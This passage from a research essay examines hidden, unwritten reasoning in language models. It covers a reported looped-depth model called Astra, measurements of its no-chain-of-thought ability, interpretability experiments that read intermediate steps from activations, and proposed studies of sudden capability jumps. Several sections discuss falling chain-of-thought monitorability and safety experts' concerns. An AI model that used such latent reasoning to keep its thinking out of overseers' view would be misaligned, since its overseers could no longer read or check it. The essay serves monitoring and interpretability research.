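In all these studies, developers chose the loop count and then found moderate or shrinking benefits. None of the studies reports a loop count at which a model suddenly became able to reason in a new way. But the models are small by frontier standards, and a second pass might help a large model more.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

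The claim that Astra uses looping first appeared in The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, shortly before the model's release. Kahn (2026) writes in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that OpenAI used recurrent depth for part of the model. Several OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of recurrent depth to keep the model's reasoning legible.

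The most specific public statement came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who put Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This rules out dozens of passes through a full-sized network for each token, but it leaves open whether any layers repeat and, if so, which ones. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra could have 200 ordinary layers, 100 layers that run twice, or 120 layers of which 80 run twice. Raschka thinks Astra very probably uses looping but notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with more ordinary layers.

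It is also unclear whether "depth" in the statement refers to the computation for one token or for a whole response. These depths differ greatly if early loops can read keys and values that later loops produced for previous tokens. There is no public evidence that Astra works this way, and Pachocki's assurance would be misleading if it did. He promised to share more about the architecture later.

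Critics objected to the technique even in limited form. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the decision "potentially reckless". Several safety experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might copy the method and run many more loops. The worry is reasonable because going from two loops to twenty requires no new idea.

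OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline in monitorability across recent frontier models, in some respects faster than they had expected.

### Astra without written steps

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevents it from reasoning in writing. Some of these tasks require an immediate number, which stops the model from working through the problem in its answer or in tool calls, as it might otherwise do without a chain of thought.

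The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured the change with problems from mathematics competitions. It ranked the problems by how long people take to solve them and found the length at which each model is right half the time when it answers in a single forward pass. AISI calls this length the model's time horizon. It was 3.6 minutes of human solving time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra.

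AISI warned that Astra's figure may be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems in training. AISI also had limited time for the tests. It returned to the subject in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports the new figures as about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 minutes for any earlier model tested. The minutes are estimates of how long a strong competition student would need. Astra's figure is therefore between six and nine times the best earlier model's in both sets of results.

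One test uses randomly generated problems so that models can't rely on memorised answers. Each problem gives four variables small starting values and then updates them line by line, for example by replacing b with b − d. The model must reply with only the final value of one variable. The tester told the models not to reason and checked that the service had recorded no reasoning tokens. Astra could handle about four times as many lines as Sol, and seven times as many as GPT-4, before its accuracy fell to half.

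Part of that lead came from guessing. Multiplication and division make some final values much more likely than others, so Astra could sometimes predict the result of a long calculation without doing every step. The tester then wrote versions that used only operations without this weakness, such as swapping two variables. All the models did worse on them, but Astra still handled about three times as many lines as any other model tested. This result and Astra's success on some four- and five-hop questions make it very unlikely that contamination explains the whole improvement.

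### How far above the trend

The random calculations show the earlier trend most clearly. If Astra's limit was seven times GPT-4's and four times Sol's, then Sol's limit was about 1.75 times GPT-4's. OpenAI's models took years to improve by that much after GPT-4's release in March 2023, and then a single release multiplied the limit by four. Even if guessing inflated that factor and the true one is three, Astra improved on Sol by more than Sol had improved on GPT-4.

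AISI's results support the same conclusion. The rise in horizon from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is a factor of 8.6, or just over three doublings. One commentator estimated that a model with Astra's general abilities should have had a horizon of five to nine minutes, which would make the measured horizon three to six times the expected one. However, the commentator made that estimate after the result was known, when it was easy to pick a comparison that would look striking.

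Time horizons also magnify improvements in a model that is already fairly reliable. Suppose a problem that takes people twice as long needs twice as many hidden steps, and each step fails independently with the same probability. A model that gets 95% of steps right has an even chance of finishing about 13 steps. At 99.4%, it has an even chance of finishing about 115. The horizon grows more than eightfold, although a test of single steps would show a gain of only 4.4 percentage points. The gain is still real, because the error rate also falls about eightfold, but the underlying change may be less dramatic than a move from 4 minutes to 31 suggests.

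Astra is a strong candidate for a discontinuity, as defined so far, when capability is plotted against release date. It far exceeded what earlier OpenAI models would have led people to expect on two unrelated kinds of problem. The evidence still lacks a forecast made in advance and a continuous measure. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether Astra is a discontinuity when capability is plotted against scale, because the company hasn't published the size or training compute of Astra or Sol. If Astra is many times larger than Sol, its latent reasoning could be normal for its size.

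### Did looping cause it?

Depth alone can't easily explain the results. If Astra used its layers as GPT-4 did, twice the depth would let it do about twice as many steps in a row, not seven times as many. So some of the improvement must come from doing more with each layer, doing steps in parallel, or guessing better.

Parallel methods weaken this argument, though. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments with shuffled cups, going from 12 to 24 layers let the network handle sequences five to six times as long, because it could combine neighbouring shuffles. Doubling depth could therefore have a large effect on problems that allow such grouping. A model can probably group only some of the steps in competition maths.

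OpenAI's explanation is better training. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that as pretraining improves, models become much smarter even without putting their reasoning into words. This fits an earlier OpenAI study, which found that models get better at reasoning without a chain of thought as they get better at predicting text. But the study also found that some architectural changes help, so OpenAI's research doesn't rule out looping as a cause.

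The system card discusses architecture only in connection with controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about what its chain of thought should contain. Astra's controllability is much higher than Sol's, and OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture are not responsible. OpenAI also reports that controllability goes together with no-CoT ability, but doesn't make the same claim about the cause of no-CoT ability. Because two abilities can rise together for different reasons, the statement about controllability is at best indirect evidence that the architecture isn't responsible for Astra's no-CoT ability.

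OpenAI also found that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which it hadn't seen in previous models. The architecture doesn't change during this training, so the rise must depend at least partly on what the model learned. If Astra's no-CoT ability rose over the same period, training would partly explain that too. OpenAI could measure this using the checkpoints it saved, but it hasn't published such a measurement.

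Some critics doubt that general progress fully explains the change. They argue that monitorability fell and no-CoT ability rose by more than the earlier trend would predict, just as a new architecture was introduced. They also suggest other possible causes, such as changes in the pretraining data or unintended pressure on the chain of thought during training. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it applied no significant direct pressure to the chain of thought.

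Raschka expects that better data and training recipes account for most of Astra's success and that looping helped a little. Research on smaller looped models supports this view, since a second pass has never given them anything close to an eightfold gain. However, those studies mostly measured loss or ordinary benchmarks, not how many steps a model can take without writing them down. Looping probably contributed to Astra's jump, but the public evidence doesn't show how much, so Astra shouldn't be treated as proof of what recurrent depth can do.

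### From hidden steps to overall capability

Whatever caused the gain, it matters for general capability only if it also helps when the model can write out its reasoning. It could help by reducing the number of tokens the model has to get right. Suppose a task needs 1,000 sequential operations and each written token is right 99% of the time. A model that does 10 operations per token needs 100 tokens and succeeds 37% of the time, while one that does 20 operations per token needs only 50 tokens and succeeds 61% of the time.

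| Operations per token | Tokens needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 13% |
| 10 | 100 | 37% |
| 20 | 50 | 61% |
| 40 | 25 | 78% |
| 86 | 12 | 89% |

Better latent reasoning thus helps written reasoning too, but smoothly, with no number of operations per token at which the task suddenly becomes possible. The last row shows the effect of going from 10 operations per token to 86, the same 8.6-fold increase as in AISI's time horizon. On a task ten times as long, that increase would raise the chance of success from 0.004% to about 31%. A sudden rise in latent reasoning could therefore look like a new ability on long tasks, even though the calculation has no threshold.

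The weakest assumption is that a token stays 99% reliable however much work goes into it. The chance of error may instead be fixed for each operation. With 10 operations per token, 99% reliability per token means about 99.9% per operation. At that rate, a token with 20 operations is only about 98% reliable, and the chance of finishing the task in 50 tokens is 0.98^50, or about 37%, the same as before. Packing more work into each token would then save time without making the model more capable.

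The calculation also assumes that the model never corrects its mistakes. If it corrects nine out of ten, doubling the hidden operations per token from 10 to 20 raises the chance of success only from 90% to 95%. Models also fail many real tasks for reasons unrelated to the number of steps, such as a missing fact or an unclear instruction.

Other departures from the sum would make sudden gains more likely. Some steps may be impossible to split across tokens because their intermediate results can't be put into words. If recognising a promising line of attack takes 15 operations within one token, a model limited to 10 will never do it, however much it writes, while a model that manages 20 might do it regularly. It is unknown whether important tasks contain many such steps.

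Latent reasoning could also affect what a model learns during reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes finds one. On a task of 10,000 operations again, a model that does 10 operations per token has about a 0.4% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. At 20 operations per token, the chance is about 48%. The model with more hidden steps would start to receive rewards on such tasks and could then improve quickly, while the other would learn almost nothing. This is a conjecture, but if it holds, a modest gain in latent reasoning could lead to a larger gain in overall capability.

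Astra allows a rough check of this because its no-CoT ability rose so much in one release. The table shows some of the scores from OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI took each model's best result at any reasoning effort, so both models could write out their steps.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (many benchmarks combined) | 60.9 | 61.2 |
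| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard maths) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar interactive puzzles) | 7.8% | 99.9% |

The combined index rose by only 0.3 points. If Astra's extra hidden steps improved written reasoning as much as the simple sum predicts, long tasks of every kind should have become much easier, and a broad index should have risen more. Some tests have little room left for improvement, but DeepSWE has room, and Astra gained less than two points there.

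Other scores did jump, most of all on ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to work out the rules of new environments and act efficiently in them. Better latent reasoning may have helped, but OpenAI had also trained Astra heavily to use computers, and it changed two settings for this test. Anthropic's Claude Fable also made a large gain on a single benchmark, going from 21.4% in version 5 to 52.6% in version 5.1 on Terminal-Bench Science. The pattern across tests looks more like the result of targeted training than of a general improvement in every written step.

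The clearest effect on written reasoning is that Astra produces less of it. Raschka points out that Astra needs fewer tokens than Sol to reach the same accuracy, as one would expect if it did more computation per token. But this too has a more ordinary explanation, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and uses fewer tokens to correct them. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and nobody has suggested that Sol's advantage comes from a new way of reasoning.

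## Evidence from inside the network

Test scores don't establish what caused Astra's gain. Researchers who can read a model's activations can check more directly whether it works through the intermediate steps.

### Presence and use

If a model answers the Tesla question with two internal lookups, the number 86 should appear somewhere in its middle layers. Researchers can look for it by training a probe to predict the age from the activations. They can also use the logit lens, which applies the model's final step for turning activations into word probabilities to an earlier layer. If "86" gets the highest probability, that layer holds the number in nearly the form the model would use to write it.

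Both methods show only that the information is present. The model might work out Tesla's age as a by-product of reading his name but get "radon" from a memorised association. A trained probe can also compute part of the answer itself, for example by learning which names go with which ages.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers run the same question about someone who died at 79, then copy the activations that hold the 79 into the Tesla run. If the answer changes from radon to gold, the later layers probably used the age stored there. The two kinds of test can give different results. In Ye and colleagues' small transformers, the bridge was readable long before copying it had much effect.

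Patching can also mislead. The copied activations may already contain "gold", in which case the second lookup never happened. If the answer stays the same, the model may still use the age but have another way to reach the answer.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used both kinds of test on Anthropic's Claude models. They read the activations with a new method, the Jacobian lens. For each word, it estimates how much a small change at a given layer would raise the chance that the model outputs that word, either immediately or later. They average the estimates over 1,000 prompts, so the lens picks up words that the model is ready to output even if it never does. The lens works in earlier layers than the logit lens does, but it finds only concepts whose names are single tokens.

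One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider component of the activations with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, each time swapping the intermediate fact for another of the same kind. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the new fact in 54% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%. To check that the "ant" component didn't already contain the answer 6, they also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate fact took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, so the model was using that fact before it had worked out the answer. This is stronger evidence of two-hop reasoning than a test score, because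 if the model had only memorised an association between the question and "8", swapping the intermediate fact would not change its answer.

The researchers also gave Opus 4.5 the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which takes three steps. The first result, 21, reached the top of the lens's ranking at a depth of about 71, on a scale from 0 to 100 through the network. The second, 42, reached the top about eight points deeper, and the answer, 49, did so only in the final layers. Patching confirmed that these were the depths where each result mattered.

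Words become readable from about 38 on this scale, and from about 92 the layers mostly prepare the next token. If every step took eight points, six or seven steps would fit in that range. This is a rough estimate from one arithmetic problem, and the model may need the earlier layers to read the numbers. Still, the estimate suggests that better training could add hidden steps without adding layers.

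### A shared format for intermediate results

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether different lookups can use the same intermediate result. They took prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and made the same swap from France to China in each. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

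A shared format like this could let latent reasoning improve suddenly. Once a model learns to write the results of its first lookups in the format, every later lookup that reads the format can use them, so many two-hop questions could become answerable at once. However, the mixed success rate suggests that no single format serves all facts. Countries worked best and numbers worst, which resembles the gap between countries and years as bridges in SOCRATES, though the lens may simply be bad at reading small numbers.

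To see what depends on these readable words, the researchers removed the ten most active ones at each position. Removing them across a wide band of layers cut Sonnet 4.5's two-hop accuracy almost to zero, but hardly affected its scores on multiple-choice exams or on judging whether a text is positive or negative. Accuracy on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately, perhaps because the written text stores results that the model would otherwise have to hold in its activations.

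The model can't hold many unrelated items this way. When it read a long list of unrelated words, only about six were readable at any one position, and only one or two at any single layer. If the same limit applies to intermediate results, problems that need many of them at once will be hard to solve without writing them down, however many layers the model has.

A model can compute something unrelated to the text it is writing. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to silently work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. When the model was partway through writing "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

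### Reading the dots

Brauer and colleagues looked for hidden steps at the filler positions in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They gave the models the chains of equations and the sums with one recalled fact, and also asked for the sum of two atomic numbers, such as tungsten's and carbon's. Other questions asked for one letter of a word the model had to recall first, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana.

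They applied the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the network, subtracted what was common to all the examples, and kept the 50 tokens with the highest total scores. They gave this list to Claude Sonnet 4.6, without the question or the answer, and asked it to guess what the model had been reasoning about. The table shows how often the hidden value was among the top two tokens and how often it was among Claude's top two guesses. When a question involved two recalled facts, both had to appear. The figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly.

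| Hidden value | Model | Top two tokens | Claude's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recalled number | DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 94% |
| Two recalled numbers | DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 82% |
| Two recalled numbers | Kimi K2 | 74% | 90% |
| Recalled word | DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 93% |
| Recalled word | Kimi K2 | 62% | 90% |
| Middle value in the equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% |

The token column is the better evidence for the two recalled numbers, because Claude could name them without seeing them in the lists. The lists often included the names of the elements from the question, and Claude knows their atomic numbers. When the researchers replaced the true numbers in the lists with random ones, Claude still named both correctly 39% of the time for DeepSeek and 28% for Kimi.

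The positions of the values also show how the model does the sum. In DeepSeek, the first atomic number was clearest at the early dots and the second at later ones. The total appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the total was missing, so the model had retrieved both numbers but failed to add them.

On the equations, the intermediate values were spread across the dots, but they appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered without filler. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler therefore seems, as the theory of filler predicts, to give an ordinary forward pass more room for computation rather than add a longer chain of steps. The comparison uses averages over one task in one model.

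### Transplanting hidden results

To test whether DeepSeek V3 uses what it stores at the dots, Brauer and colleagues paired questions that required adding the same number to different facts. They copied the keys and values stored for 100 dots from one question's run, the donor, into the other's. The donor's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th among the model's possible next tokens. In 13% of the 500 pairs, it became the model's answer.

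On the equations, the donor's answer rose from 236th place to 15th. The transplant changed the model's output in 35% of 409 pairs, but the model gave the donor's answer in only 6%. When the transplant changed the output, it usually disrupted the model's calculation without replacing it with the donor's, perhaps because the model could still read its own question directly.

A further test rules out general disruption as the explanation for the higher rankings. On sums of two atomic numbers, copying all 53 filler positions moved the donor's answer up 70 places. Copying only the 12 positions where the first number was readable moved it up 65 places, while copying the other 41 moved it up 12. DeepSeek's answers therefore depend on the intermediate results stored at particular filler positions, but full swaps were rare, which suggests that using these positions is only one of the ways it reaches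 the answer.

### Do vectors hold a chain of steps?

Models trained to reason in vectors should be an easier case, because their training gives them a place to put each step. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer CODI model on a task with known intermediate results. The model must repeatedly multiply a running number by the next input, add 1, and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. With the inputs 3, 4 and 5, it should get 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, then 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which leaves 16.

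On two-hop problems like this one, the intermediate result was readable in all six of the model's vectors. Liang and Pan then changed the second input, which made the answer wrong, and copied activations back from the original run. Restoring the activations at the marker just before the vectors brought accuracy back to 100% when done at the right layer. Restoring the first or second vector recovered most of the accuracy, but restoring a later one had no effect. In another test, they let the answer position read only one of the six vectors at a time, and any one of the first four was enough to recover most of the accuracy. Neither test showed that the model used the last two vectors, even though the intermediate result was just as readable there.

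On three-hop problems, both intermediate results appeared. On problems with four to 31 hops, only the last one or two did, and giving the model as many as 20 vectors didn't lengthen the chain.

The model could do without the full chain because many steps in this task discard information about earlier inputs. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders after division by 50. About 59% of the possible inputs lose information in this way, so the last few inputs largely determine the answer. When Liang and Pan divided by 41, a prime number, no step lost information. Accuracy fell sharply, and even the last intermediate result was no longer readable.

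A score on 31-hop problems can therefore greatly overstate how many steps a model performs. The score can also jump when a model learns to ignore the early inputs. Guessing inflated Astra's lead on random calculations in a similar way.

### Readable vectors that the answer doesn't need

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) found readable steps in Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. One word problem asks how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The numbers 30, 40 and 70 appeared in that order in Coconut's vectors. When a model answered a problem correctly, the researchers could find a complete correct solution 65% to 93% of the time, depending on the model, if they counted numbers in the question as part of the solution. Solutions to other problems turned up only 2%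 to 8% of the time.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed a number in the question and checked whether the readable result changed to match. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, every step passed all three such checks in 67% of correct answers. This shows that the question controls what is in the vectors. It doesn't show that the vectors control the answer, and the paper doesn't claim that they do.

To test that, they cut the reasoning short after zero to five of the six vectors. The models needed at least some of the vectors on word problems, but their answers to logic puzzles almost never changed, even with no vectors.

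Aswal and colleagues got similar results when they removed the vectors from their own GPT-2 models. The table shows accuracy with and without the vectors. The last row shows the version with ordinary placeholder tokens, which passes no hidden state back to the input.

| Model | Logic puzzles, with and without | Word problems, with and without |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0%, 97.8% | 35.7%, 7.7% |
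| Coconut, training stages partly mixed | 96.0%, 91.8% | 30.8%, 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0%, 80.0% | 41.8%, 25.6% |
| Placeholder tokens | 95.4%, 95.6% | 26.4%, 21.4% |

A model can come to depend on its vectors without being able to do more because of them, so Coconut's collapse on word problems may not mean that the vectors add a lot of ability. When its training stages were partly mixed, so that the model also practised with fewer vectors, it did better without them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found something similar when they trained each model to answer in three ways: immediately, with written steps or with vectors. On word problems, using vectors beat answering immediately by at most 5.9 points, and in two of the four models it was slightly worse.

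The logic puzzles show how a visible pattern can lead to the wrong explanation. Hao and colleagues had interpreted Coconut's vectors as a search along several paths at once, because the probabilities they decoded gradually concentrated on the steps that led to the goal. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in the placeholder version, so passing vectors back can't be the cause. On word problems, the placeholder version held more readable intermediate results than CODI but scored 15 points lower.

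The vectors did have some effect on the puzzles. Some answers changed when Aswal and colleagues greatly amplified the directions to which the model's error was most sensitive. They therefore argue that a vector's influence is a matter of degree, and that researchers should measure it before trying to interpret the vector.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, describing the early vectors as critical to the answer, but their results suggest that the vectors play a modest role. Removing every vector changed 10.7% of answers. Replacing all the vectors with those from another problem changed 2.5% of answers, compared with 95% when the researchers transplanted written steps instead. Small edits to an early vector changed up to 24% of answers, but the researchers used the correct answer to choose each edit. This shows that they can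 steer the model by editing its vectors, but doesn't show that the model normally uses them to reason.

### Seeing a mechanism form before scores rise

Tests on a finished model can show that it chains two lookups, but not whether that ability appeared within a few hundred training steps or grew over months. To find out, researchers have to run the same tests on earlier checkpoints. During training on modular addition, internal measures began to change thousands of epochs before the test score did.

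DeepSeek's wrong answers suggest a possible early sign of a sudden jump in capability. If a checkpoint scores near zero on sums of two recalled facts but both numbers can be read from its internal state, the model already recalls the facts and only fails to add them. Its score could then rise quickly, but the developer would have some warning.

Readable values alone would produce many false alarms, though, because a model can compute results it doesn't use, as Ye and colleagues' and Liang and Pan's models did. Patching is more reliable and can also measure a stored result's influence on a continuous scale. When a transplant moves the donor's answer from 96th place to 11th, the stored result clearly has an influence, even if the model's output rarely changes. If that influence grew steadily across checkpoints while the score stayed flat, a later jump in the score would be the end of a gradual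 process. If the influence and the jump in score both appeared between the same two checkpoints, the case for a real discontinuity would be much stronger.

The patching results from DeepSeek, Claude and the vector models all come from fully trained networks, so they support the premise that models do multi-step work internally but provide little evidence of how suddenly models learn to do it. The closest thing to a trend is that successful swaps rose from 54% in Haiku 4.5 to 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5, with no further rise in Opus 4.5, but three models are too few to show a threshold. Aswal and colleagues have released all the intermediate checkpoints of their models, so others can trace when the vectors began to affect the answers. Only OpenAI has the access to do this for Astra.

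## Experiments that would settle the question

Most of the evidence so far comes either from commercial models whose size and training are secret or from networks too small to resemble them. Neither can show why no-CoT scores sometimes rise suddenly. There are four main explanations:

- Scoring: the accuracy of each hidden step improves smoothly, but all-or-nothing marking makes the rise look abrupt.
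- Separate skills: models learn each skill suddenly, such as using one particular fact as a second hop, but at different times, so the average rises smoothly.
- General threshold: at some point a model acquires a way of chaining steps that works for many subjects at once.
- Design change: a developer changes the architecture or the training method, and the next model does much better than the old trend predicts.

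More than one can be true. For example, a looped model might cross a general threshold that an ordinary model of the same size would not. But they make different predictions:

| Evidence | Scoring | Separate skills | General threshold | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous scores | Smooth | Jumps on single facts, smooth on average | Jump on many subjects together | Smooth within each design, with a gap between designs |
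| Seeds | Similar scores at each size | Similar averages, but skills appear in a different order | Every run jumps, though perhaps at different times | The gap appears whatever the seed |
| Checkpoints | Steady improvement | Many small jumps | One large, lasting jump | A higher curve from the point where the change begins |
| No-CoT against CoT accuracy | Both follow from accuracy on single steps | No-CoT catches up one fact at a time | No-CoT jumps while CoT and single-step accuracy barely move | No-CoT rises more than CoT compared with the old design |
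| Internal mechanisms | Existing circuits become more reliable | Each fact becomes usable separately | One new circuit serves many subjects | The added layers, loops or training produce the extra steps |

The scoring explanation fails if a continuous measure also rises far above its forecast. But the probability of "radon" could jump simply because a model has learned to answer with the name of an element, so researchers should compare it with the probabilities of other elements.

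The separate-skills explanation is wrong if the model starts answering questions on unrelated subjects at the same checkpoint, including questions about facts that never appeared in two-hop text. We can rule out a general threshold if different subjects improve at unrelated times, or if tests with more model sizes and seeds show gradual improvement instead of a jump. The design explanation fails if a model without the design change makes the same jump on the same data and compute.

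### One model family, trained many times

The most useful experiment would be to train one open family of models at many sizes, with several seeds for each size and many saved checkpoints. Pythia is a good template. Each Pythia run that Baherwani and colleagues studied has 154 checkpoints, saved at doubling intervals up to step 512 and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000.

Baherwani and colleagues used a binary search, repeatedly testing the middle checkpoint and discarding the half that couldn't contain the jump. This takes about eight tests instead of 154, but it works only if a model never loses an ability once it has gained it. That was true of their tasks but may not be true of latent reasoning, since Wen and colleagues saw two-hop accuracy rise and fall between neighbouring checkpoints. A study of latent reasoning should therefore test every checkpoint.

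At each checkpoint, the researchers would test the model on single facts, on two-hop and three-hop combinations of those facts, and on the same combinations with the steps written out. The questions should cover several unrelated subjects and include invented facts, some of which never appear in two-hop text.

Researchers could then find out what changed at each jump. Baherwani and colleagues copied each attention head's pattern, which determines the tokens it reads, from the first checkpoint after a jump into the last one before it. Copying the patterns of the 16 most influential heads together recovered most of the gain. The earlier model could already do most of the task, but its attention heads weren't reading the right tokens.

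The same technique could distinguish separate skills from a general threshold. Suppose a model suddenly becomes able to answer two-hop questions about chemical elements. Researchers would find the attention heads responsible, copy their attention patterns into a checkpoint from before the jump, and then ask it two-hop questions about capitals, award winners and invented people. The heads would be part of a general mechanism if those answers improved too, but the model would have learned a narrower skill if only its answers about elements improved.

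The Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues used are probably too small for this, because in some tests two-hop reasoning barely appeared even at 8 billion parameters. Researchers could add simple two-hop text to the pretraining data so that the ability appears in smaller models, but a threshold moved this way might not behave like one produced by ordinary text. *Signal and Noise* (2025) also warns that small experiments don't always predict large models reliably.

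### How many questions, sizes and seeds

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 300 questions at 50% accuracy, that is √(0.25/300), or 2.9 percentage points. The last column of the table shows how far apart two models' scores must be for chance to be an unlikely explanation, assuming the models answer separate sets of questions.

| Questions | Standard error at 50% accuracy | Clear difference between two models |
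|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 14 points |
| 300 | 2.9 points | 8 points |
| 1,200 | 1.4 points | 4 points |
| 2,500 | 1.0 point | 2.8 points |

Giving both models the same questions usually makes the comparison more precise, but reusing the same facts across questions makes it less precise. If 300 questions consist of 30 groups of ten, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.2, the test is only as informative as 107 independent questions, and the standard error is 4.8 points.

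Time horizons can be much less precise. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes on 228 tasks, mostly in software, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. These tests let models write out their reasoning, but a horizon measured without chain of thought would have the same problem. When METR revised its tasks and testing software, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Researchers looking for a jump therefore need to use the same tasks and testing software throughout.

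More test questions can't make up for too few model sizes. Suppose accuracy rises smoothly from 10% to 90% as training compute grows tenfold. Two models with a tenfold difference in compute could score 10% and 90%, but a sudden step could produce the same scores. If each model instead has twice the compute of the one before, the smooth curve gives scores of about 4%, 12%, 34%, 66%, 88% and 97%. A step would give only low scores followed by high ones, and 300 questions are easily enough to distinguish the two patterns.

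The researchers also need to train each model size with several random seeds. Suppose each run either learns to chain facts or fails completely, and the success rates at four neighbouring sizes, from smallest to largest, are 12%, 34%, 66% and 88%. With one run per size, there is a 73% chance that no smaller model succeeds while a larger one fails. The results would fit a sharp threshold, even though the chance of success rises gradually. The chance that all runs fit such a threshold falls to 5% with three runs per size and 0.5% with five.

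Five runs at each model size may still be too few to detect a steeper slope. If all five fail at one size, the true success rate there could be as high as 45% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). If ten out of ten fail, the limit is 26%. Bringing it below 10% takes at least 29 runs, all of them failures.

The researchers should also publish every run's score, because different sets of scores can have the same average. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 small models at each of several depths to turn statements into questions, and tested whether they had learned the correct grammatical rule. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. An average of 70% could mean that every model had partly learned the rule, or that seven in ten had learned it fully and the rest had not learned it at all.

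Continuous scores can also separate runs that have similar accuracy. In the exam experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, most runs scored close to 0% when exam questions made up 5% of the training mix. But their losses on the exam fell into separate clusters, so some runs had made more progress than their accuracy showed.

A reasonable design would have eight model sizes, each trained with twice the compute of the last, and ten seeds per size, for 80 runs. Together, the runs would use about 20 times as much compute as one run of the largest model. If that model had 8 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, one run would take about 5 × 10²² operations and the whole study about 10²⁴, slightly more than Meta needed to train the largest LLaMA 2 model. To save money, researchers could train one run at every size, find where scores rise, and add seeds only around that point.

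### Looped and unlooped models

Because looping adds depth and computation but no weights, a fair test needs at least two ordinary models for comparison:

| Model | Layers | Width | Layer applications in a row | Weights in the layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped | 24, run twice | Normal | 48 | Normal |
| Deep | 48, run once | Normal | 48 | Double |
| Wide | 24, run once | About 1.4 times normal | 24 | Double |

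The looped, deep and wide models would all train on the same text and do about the same amount of arithmetic per token. If the looped and deep models both beat the wide one on two-hop questions, extra depth would be the likely cause. If only the looped model did better, the benefit would probably come from reusing the same weights, which lets the second pass look up facts stored in any layer. If all three scored the same, looping would not explain a jump at that size.

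The researchers could also run a trained looped model with fewer loops to see which questions it can no longer answer correctly. A model that has always run two loops may fail with one just because it was never trained that way, so they would need to vary the number of loops during training, as Huginn's developers did.

Researchers would also have to repeat the comparison at several model sizes. A ten-point lead for the looped model at every size would be a steady advantage, whereas no lead at the first five sizes and a 40-point lead at the sixth would probably mean that looping had helped it cross a threshold.

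Developers often change the training data and the architecture in the same release, so a full study would also train each of the three models on two datasets, one with extra two-hop text. This kind of evidence is missing for Astra. If looping alone added five points and the extra text alone added five, but together they added 40, neither change alone would explain the jump.

### Forecasts registered in advance

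Researchers can publish a forecast before training ends, so that they don't choose a trend to suit the result. The forecast would include the exact test, the expected range and how large a rise would count as a discontinuity.

Howe tested forecasts of this kind on small transformers learning to copy a repeated sequence. This ability depends on an attention head that reads the previous token, and the head forms before the ability appears. In 30 runs with identical settings, the ability appeared 825 to 1,125 steps after the head reached a set strength, with a median of 975 steps. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but typically gave only 50 steps' warning.

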